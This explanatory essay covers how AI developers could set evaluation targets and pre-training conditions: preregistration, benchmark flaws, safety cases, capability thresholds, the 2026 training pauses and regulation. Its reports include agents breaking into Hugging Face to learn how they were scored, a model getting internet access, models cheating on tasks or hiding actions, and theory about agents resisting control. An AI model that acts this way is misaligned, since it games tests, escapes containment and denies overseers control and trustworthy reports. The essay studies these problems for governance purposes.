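*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a 2022 Stanford paper, recommended that developers "explicitly declare how their models should be evaluated" and say how general each model is and when people should prefer it. The paper tested 30 models in the same way, with five worked examples in the prompt, and acknowledged that this was unfair to some, such as T0++, which was designed to work without examples. Details of the prompt can move the same model's accuracy on the same test from 30 to 80 per cent, so a developer that declares no procedure beforehand can later pick one that gives a high score.

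HELM doesn't ask for the declaration before training, and even declarations made at release are often incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers supplied none.

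The framework in *Evaluation Cards* includes preregistration, which means recording hypotheses, tests and success criteria before the results are known. But the paper's monitoring tool collects only information that is likely to appear in published documents, so it leaves separate registries to record decisions made before a test.

### Predictions on the record

People who study finished models seem to preregister more often than people who build them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before collecting any data, the researchers locked a file containing their predictions, the pass and fail criteria, the exact prompts and the scripts that judge the answers. If they find a mistake later, they leave the original file in place. Without a locked file, it would be easy to reword a criterion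 written in ordinary language once the answers are in.

Researchers can also commit to testing models that are not out yet. This guards against p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, because nobody can try analyses on a model that doesn't exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports trying 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registering a full protocol on 25 March 2026. The protocol covered future models from four companies and said which kinds would qualify. Six qualifying models came out afterwards. Grok 4.20 provided the main test, and the other five showed whether the result lasted.

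A preregistration is more informative if it specifies which results would prove its forecasts wrong. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists 11 forecasts about models expected later in the year, each with a threshold for failure. One fails if the score is above 8.5 or below 6.5. The researchers registered these forecasts only internally, so readers have to trust them about the date. Howe's public record of induction forecasts is easier to check. He included "kill clauses", conditions that would count against his predictions, and reported the two that were triggered.

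Marin has preregistered the loss of its large runs, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and some of its programming scores. Both developers forecast the results they expected without setting a pass mark, which is the result that would be good enough. An evaluation target needs a pass mark as well as a forecast. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the largest models, would make forecasts compulsory. An applicant for approval would predict its model's benchmark scores at several points during training, and the regulator would scrutinise those predictions. Developers of very novel models could give wide ranges and revise them during training.

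### Whether the test measures the ability

A developer can set a target in advance and meet it on a test that measures the wrong thing. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of the construct validity of medical benchmarks. The study found significant gaps between benchmark results and real clinical competence, even for the top-scoring models.

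Kearns proposes a way to quantify construct validity in his master's thesis at Oxford. He starts from a flaw in earlier attempts to infer abilities from test scores. If someone gave spelling and long-jump tests to children aged 4 to 16, the scores would rise together because older children do better at both, but this wouldn't mean that a single talent lies behind spelling and jumping. Size affects language models' scores in the same way. When Kearns applied the usual method to 4,395 models, he found one dominant "ability" that accounted for 72 per cent of the variation shared between tests and mostly tracked model size.

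His own model includes size explicitly. In simplified form:

ability = *a* + *b* × log(size) + *u*

score = *f*(ability) + *e*

Here *u* is how much better or worse a model is than expected for its size, *f* is an S-shaped curve, and *e* is measurement error. Kearns estimates several abilities at once. One is linked to simple counting and parsing, another to reasoning and sensitivity to meaning, and a third, found mainly in the largest models, to keeping track of many steps.

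If these abilities are real, they should help predict scores on a test left out of the analysis. Kearns left out each of 19 tests in turn. His method's average prediction error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the best rival method, and it did better on 12 of the 19 tests. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). The tests were also all artificial puzzles, mostly multiple-choice. The method could help a developer notice that two "reasoning" tests don't measure the same thing, but it can't show that models with high scores give pharmacists good advice. To show that, someone would have to compare the scores with the models' performance in that job.

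### Specifications with proofs

The strictest proposal, set out by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), is to replace test scores with proof. It requires three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The proof may show only that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

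A small invented case shows how this works. An AI system chooses doses of a drug, and the specification is that the concentration in the patient's blood must never exceed 10 units. According to the world model, half the drug leaves the body between doses:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 0.5*x*ₙ + *d*ₙ

Here *x*ₙ is the concentration after dose *n*, and *d*ₙ is the amount that the next dose adds. Suppose a simple program blocks any dose that would add more than 5. If the concentration is at most 10 now, it will be at most 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10 after the next dose, and the same is true after every later dose. Unlike any list of tests, this proof covers every dose the AI system could propose, including one that results from an ability nobody knew it had.

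The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, however. If a patient with failing kidneys clears only a fifth of the drug between doses, the concentration can rise from 10 to 13 and eventually approach 25. The patient would be poisoned even though the proof was correct. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because nobody has a mathematical description of how a reply affects its reader, or an agreed formula for harm.

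In 2026 this is still a research programme. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on it under the name Safeguarded AI. Engineers prove properties of computer chips and small, critical pieces of software, but no leading developer appears to have published such a proof for the behaviour of a general-purpose model.

### One page for an imaginary run

Well short of proof, a developer could write a page like this before training. The model and all the numbers are invented.

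| Line | Statement |
|---|---|
| Planned run | General language model, 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, then reinforcement learning |
| Intended uses | Answering hospital pharmacists' questions about doses; extracting terms from English contracts; repairing faults in Python programs |
| Dose test | 2,000 unpublished questions. Forecast 94% correct (90% interval: 91 to 96). Failure: below 92% |
| Contract test | 300 unpublished contracts. Forecast 90% of terms found (85 to 93). Failure: below 88% |
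| Repair test | 400 unpublished faults, one attempt each. Forecast 62% repaired (50 to 71). Failure: below 55% |
| Scoring rule | An attempt that breaks the test's rules counts as a failure |
| Unwelcome abilities | Writing working exploits; escaping from a sandbox; hiding actions from a monitor |
| Further failures | Any success in 1,000 attempts at each unwelcome ability |

An outsider could use the first line to check whether the finished model came from the planned run and how far the forecasts went beyond earlier runs. They could also compare the list of uses with the developer's advertising. If the company later sold the model to tax advisers, the advisers could see that none of its tests covered tax.

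The tests must stay secret, but the developer can still prove that it didn't change them by publishing a cryptographic hash of each test file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents, and changing even a single comma produces a different string. Anyone who receives the file after the test can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

The number of questions determines how precise each result can be. With 2,000 questions and a true score of 94 per cent, chance in the choice of questions typically shifts the result by no more than about one point either way, so the test can distinguish a score of 94 from one of 92. With 100 questions the margin would be nearly five points, too wide for the pass mark to mean much.

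Separating the forecast from the pass mark also helps. A result of 91.5 per cent on the dose test would match the forecast but fail. A result of 99 per cent would pass but fall well outside the forecast interval, which should make the developer wonder what else it had misjudged, or whether the questions had leaked.

An outsider can check the intervals too, though not from a single run. If the three tests were independent, an honest forecaster would still miss at least one 90 per cent interval 27 per cent of the time. A developer could also avoid ever being wrong by always forecasting "between 10 and 99 per cent". Statisticians discourage this with a penalty, which for a 90 per cent interval is

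penalty = width of the interval + 20 × distance of the result outside it

The dose forecast would have a penalty of 5 if the result fell inside the interval and 25 if the result was 90 per cent. The evasive forecast would have a penalty of 89 almost every time. Forecasters can expect the lowest average penalty over many runs if they state the range they really believe. The intervals here are wide because forecasts for single tests are often wrong by several points. Schaeffer and colleagues hope that researchers will design tests whose results are easier to predict from smaller models, which would allow narrower intervals.

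If a model failed all 1,000 attempts in a test for an unwelcome ability, that would suggest a success rate below about 0.3 per cent, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model performs as well as it can. A skilled attacker with better prompts might succeed much more often.

No large developer is known to have published a page like this for a frontier model. There are also the questions of what should happen after a failed test and who could enforce the consequences.

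### When the measure becomes the target

The main objection to fixed targets is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. HELM quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 400 questions, and each version has a true score of 80 per cent. Chance typically moves each result by about two points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 84 per cent on average. With a pass mark of 83, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one version will pass, and the developer could release it even though none has a true score that high. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting by companies distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard later renamed LMArena.

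Coding tests have a worse recent record. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop using a benchmark that OpenAI had created and much of the industry had used since 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. It examined 27.6 per cent of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. Some of the problems and solutions had also appeared in models' training data, which OpenAI compares to giving students the exam paper beforehand.

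OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. A few months later OpenAI audited that one too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to Hyrax's blog post *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), the audit came out on 8 July, covered 731 public tasks and led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation.

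Goodhart's law explains only part of this. It clearly applies to models that have learned the answers, but a test that rejects correct code would be faulty even if nobody had aimed for a high score. The two issues make each other worse. As models improve, faulty problems cause a larger share of the remaining failures, and a developer that still wants a higher score has to get past the faults.

In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust, but they show how much can depend on one scoring rule. If OpenAI had promised a horizon of 40 hours without saying how to treat cheating, it could have claimed success while a critic called the same attempts a failure. The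 scoring rule in the imaginary statement would settle such an argument in advance, provided that the evaluators noticed the cheating.

### Three replies and their limits

A hidden test deals with leaked answers, and also with the 20 versions if the developer must choose one before submitting it and gets a single attempt. But secrecy makes faults harder to find. OpenAI found the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them. A hidden test therefore needs an auditor who can see the questions, or an organisation willing to publish each set after use and pay for a new one. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from attacking the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how their scorer worked.

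Using several measures makes it harder to raise one number at the expense of everything else. HELM measured seven things, including accuracy, fairness and robustness. It tested robustness by making small changes to the questions, such as adding typing errors. On questions about stories, one model with 530 billion parameters had the third-highest accuracy, at 72.6 per cent, but fell to 38.9 per cent when the questions were altered. A target for accuracy alone would have missed this weakness. But one model will usually be better on some measures and worse on others, and HELM offers no single way to combine them. A developer that decides how much each measure counts after seeing the results can make almost any model look good. Setting a minimum for each measure beforehand avoids this.

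Outside evaluators can catch errors and selective reporting, but they can rarely compare their results with the developer's. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half the cases.

Two organisations can get the same scores on a flawed benchmark, so an outside evaluator needs to examine the questions as well as repeat the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety checked its own test set-up by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This was a useful check that both had run the benchmark in the same way, but OpenAI estimated that 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

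Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason not to train towards the test or consult it every week, but a weaker reason not to have one. Developers without a fixed target still compete on public benchmarks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that the race for top scores brings money and reputation even when the scores are a poor guide to real use. A developer has far less opportunity to optimise for a secret test that it takes only once, at the end.

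### Abilities that no list includes

HELM's researchers first drew up a broad scheme of uses and qualities worth measuring, then chose part of it to test, so that readers could see what was left out. The omissions included clinical, financial and educational text, and the use of models for fraud. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) considers HELM far ahead of standard practice but not a robust evaluation of models' abilities or risks. For example, HELM's test for recognising favourable and unfavourable opinions used only film reviews in English.

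Such a scheme can reveal gaps only among uses someone has thought of. HELM noted that companies were already selling language models to write advertising copy, a task outside the field's usual research. A list drawn up before training will likewise miss some uses, and it may miss dangers too.

With open-ended testing, developers can at least estimate how much testers are still missing, using a method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose outside testers have recorded 500 cases of unwanted behaviour, and 20 of them belong to kinds that appeared only once. The chance that the next case will be a new kind is roughly 20 ÷ 500, or 4 per cent. A developer could promise to keep testing until this figure fell below 1 per cent, and to add each new kind of behaviour to the list for the next model.

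The estimate holds only if later use resembles the testing. More short tests of Mythos Preview would have lowered the estimate without making it easier to find the behaviour that occurred in long working sessions.

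## What conditions could be required before a training run?

Some proposals set conditions that a developer must meet before training starts, because early versions of a model can do damage before testers finish checking them against a list of intended uses and unwelcome abilities. The developer might have to show, for example, that its best existing model cannot escape the sandbox, or that staff can stop the run within a minute. Describing the new model's purpose would not satisfy these conditions, and a developer could meet them all without knowing what the model is for.

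### From a danger to a stop

Companies mostly base their conditions on capability thresholds. To set a threshold, a developer defines a dangerous ability, chooses a test for it, and decides which result counts as too high and what to do if a model gets that result. For example, a developer could have each saved copy of the model try 1,000 times to escape from a sandbox and, if any attempt succeeds, halt training until engineers have fixed the flaw that made the escape possible.

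Published thresholds describe dangers much more clearly than the tests for them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another covers models that could substitute for the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind. The other two cover the automation of research and sabotage by models that companies rely on heavily. But Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

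The original policy was more specific. It called for tests each time effective compute grew fourfold, with a sixfold safety buffer. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra compute.) The buffer has to be larger than the gap between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at effective compute *T*, and the developer sets the alarm at the level of ability expected at *T*/6. A model that is just below the alarm at one test can have at most 4*T*/6, or two thirds of *T*, at the next, so the alarm goes off before the model becomes dangerous. With a threefold buffer, the model could reach 4*T*/3 by the next test and would already be dangerous.

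This works only if the developer knows which test score corresponds to a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute, and forecasts of individual abilities are rarely that accurate. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It also dropped prespecified tests, which it said could miss new risks or be too cautious. These are reasonable grounds, but a developer that chooses its tests after training may, even unintentionally, choose ones that the model passes. It could guard against this by fixing a minimum set of tests in advance, which it could add to but not remove from.

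A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 each year, it would have to grow by a factor of 81. Even with these numbers, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. When Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic's estimates of how much its own progress trend had steepened ranged from below a factor of two to above it. Anthropic attributed the change to human researchers, which would probably have kept the model under the threshold anyway.

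### When the tests come

Under most current policies, developers test a model that already exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that developers typically test during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A run that grows to 100 times the effective compute of the last model tested would need six tests along the way under that rule, compared with three if tests were required at every fourfold increase.

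The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

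A Critical rating doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop work or withhold the model. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the text dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release, both of which come after training has begun.

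Anthropic publishes a general report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders read about the risk.

### Anthropic's narrower promise

In 2024 Anthropic was still committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. It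 admits that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two cases, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

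"Highly capable" here means over the threshold for automated research, so neither promise covers a model whose only dangerous skill is hacking. The promises also lapse if Anthropic is level with a rival whose precautions are weak or unknown, which seems the most likely situation. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this is an intention that leaves the company to decide at the time.

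### A safety case for training

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer still has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. One way to argue that they are is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them for decisions about developing AI systems, which includes training, as well as deploying them.

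OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, says the requirement also covers starting a run.

The developer has to make a case for three layers of protection. Alignment training should make the model less likely to misbehave, and the developer's evidence for this includes automatic and manual checks for training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Containment should limit what a misbehaving model can reach, so the developer repeatedly attacks its own sandboxes to find weaknesses. Monitoring should catch whatever still goes wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should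 track whether models recognise when they are being tested and set specific thresholds for blocking.

A safety case that relies on several layers of protection can look stronger than it is. In an invented example, a model makes 10,000 attempts at forbidden actions during a run. If the sandbox stops 99 per cent of them and the monitor catches 99 per cent of the rest, one succeeds. But the 100 attempts that get past the sandbox may be the most skilful, and if the monitor catches only half of them, 50 succeed. A good safety case therefore needs evidence about how the layers fail together, as well as each layer's success rate.

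OpenAI also says that someone else on the team should write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and that the people running the training have to respond to it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then each have a veto. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new weakness that might invalidate the argument, every run that depends on the argument should pause.

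The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could finish pretraining without a safety case. Some of the evidence for a safety case comes from training itself, since OpenAI recommends attacking the sandboxes with saved copies of the model from frontier runs. The developer therefore can't complete the case before the run starts and has to renew it as the model improves. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to formalize the practices.

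In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's full list would be a great improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants a model's attempt to break out to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. This seems right, because blocked attempts are the least harmful way for a developer to learn that its alignment training has failed.

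### The pauses of 2026

The two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both stopped some of their training in 2026. The main sources are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and, for September, a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How it ended |
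|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run | The training resumed after two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic, reported 1 September | Unauthorised actions by its models in hacking tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Most work had resumed by 1 September |
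| OpenAI, September | On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | It ended after 11 days |

The August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company paused partly because Astra looked likely to reach the threshold for a Critical rating, which requires safeguards during development. The other triggers were incidents. Nobody stopped a run on the basis of a forecast that the finished model would be too dangerous.

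OpenAI's decision to hold off on its largest run is the closest of these to a condition before training. OpenAI said it would first use smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. But it did not specify in its announcement what results these had to produce, so outsiders had no standard for judging the evidence.

The September incident suggests that the August safeguards were incomplete. OpenAI had described network controls designed to keep a single breach from giving a model internet access, but a model got past them through a configuration error. OpenAI had only started to implement the stronger requirements in August, so the cause may have been unfinished work rather than a bad plan. Even so, a condition that allows training to resume before the work is finished is weak.

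IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. The new system shortens only the time between the order to stop and the output stopping.

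These safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. The pauses show that a company's confidence in its own safeguards may be a poor guide to whether they work. On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Axios reported that Anthropic had also paused some work.

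### What the law requires before release

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws of California and New York require a developer to get permission before training a model. Most of the duties they impose begin at release, but some begin earlier.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training starts. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks (including those from development), report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer's technical documentation must include the tasks the model is meant to perform, but the developer does not have to write them down before training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only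 for research before they reach the market, so the Act has less power over a model that never leaves the company.

A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to keep developing the model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest European equivalent of a condition during training. However, signing is voluntary, Meta declined in 2025, and each company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk.

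Compute is a convenient legal trigger because a developer can calculate it in advance, but it is crude. By the usual estimate, pretraining DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, and later training could easily push the total above it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report to the state on risks from internal use. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A company with a weak framework could meet much of this by describing the framework accurately.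 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian law and the European code, applies mainly to models the company has released, and to internal models only for some risks.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to have security against theft, the means to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol before they began training. The governor vetoed it. An inspector could have checked these preparations before the model existed, but could not have checked in the same way that the model would be unable to write exploits.

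American federal agencies have so far relied on advice. In October 2026, three of them published voluntary practices for developers, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices advise starting or resuming training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. They also advise using independent auditors, but they let the leaders decide what should satisfy them.

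### When no test is safe

All these rules assume that someone can test a dangerous model without causing a disaster. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods. Such an agent, if sufficiently capable, may get more reward by preventing people from withholding it.

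If a tester gives the agent no real chance to take control, an agent capable enough to notice this may behave well because misbehaviour would gain it nothing, so the test shows little. If the tester does give it a real chance, the test itself is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should monitor and control the resources needed to build them.

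Of the proposals here, theirs sets the clearest condition before training because it prevents the run altogether. But it is hard to decide which runs it covers. Developers already use reinforcement learning to train agents for tasks that take hours, and there is no agreement on how far ahead an agent must plan, or how capable it must be, for the argument to apply. Testers can also learn something from an agent that is not yet good at recognising tests, or from its internal states, as Anthropic did when it found signs that Mythos Preview was hiding its actions. That weakens the case for an immediate ban on all such agents. However, these methods don't help with an agent that can evade them too, and a developer may not know when it has built one.

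### Who sets the conditions

Capability thresholds specify only what to avoid, so they can't replace evaluation targets for intended uses. A model could stay below every threshold and still be useless to a pharmacist. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe in a stated context, so a safety case for release depends on the intended uses. For training, the context is the developer's own computers, and the developer can make the argument without knowing who will eventually use the model.

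More worryingly, companies write the rules they are supposed to obey. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, had already complained that companies did not rigorously justify their numerical thresholds. She also wanted developers to be accountable when they wrongly judge a dangerous model to be safe.

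Companies can reply that a policy written in 2023 ought to change as they learn more, and some revisions have made the rules stricter. Outsiders are also getting more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic has promised a yearly outside check that it follows its own procedures. But while outside reviewers can embarrass a developer, they can't stop a run. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy still make the final decision on most risk reports, and they need the board's approval only when the argument depends heavily on the risks other companies are already creating.

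Competition is the hardest problem, since a developer that stops alone may fall behind. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will still accept delays of weeks, but not years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries". Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could give each company better evidence about its rivals' precautions, and Anthropic's conditional promises require that kind of evidence.

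*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reported on 1 December that OpenAI wanted developers to agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards worked before passing each one. OpenAI did not set the thresholds but suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model had reached one. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.37 gives a perplexity of about 10.7. Developers can forecast loss well before a large run, so a limit on perplexity could apply before training begins. Rival developers would have to measure perplexity on the same text and adjust for differences in how they split text into tokens. They would also need the other tests, because two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how well they break into computers.
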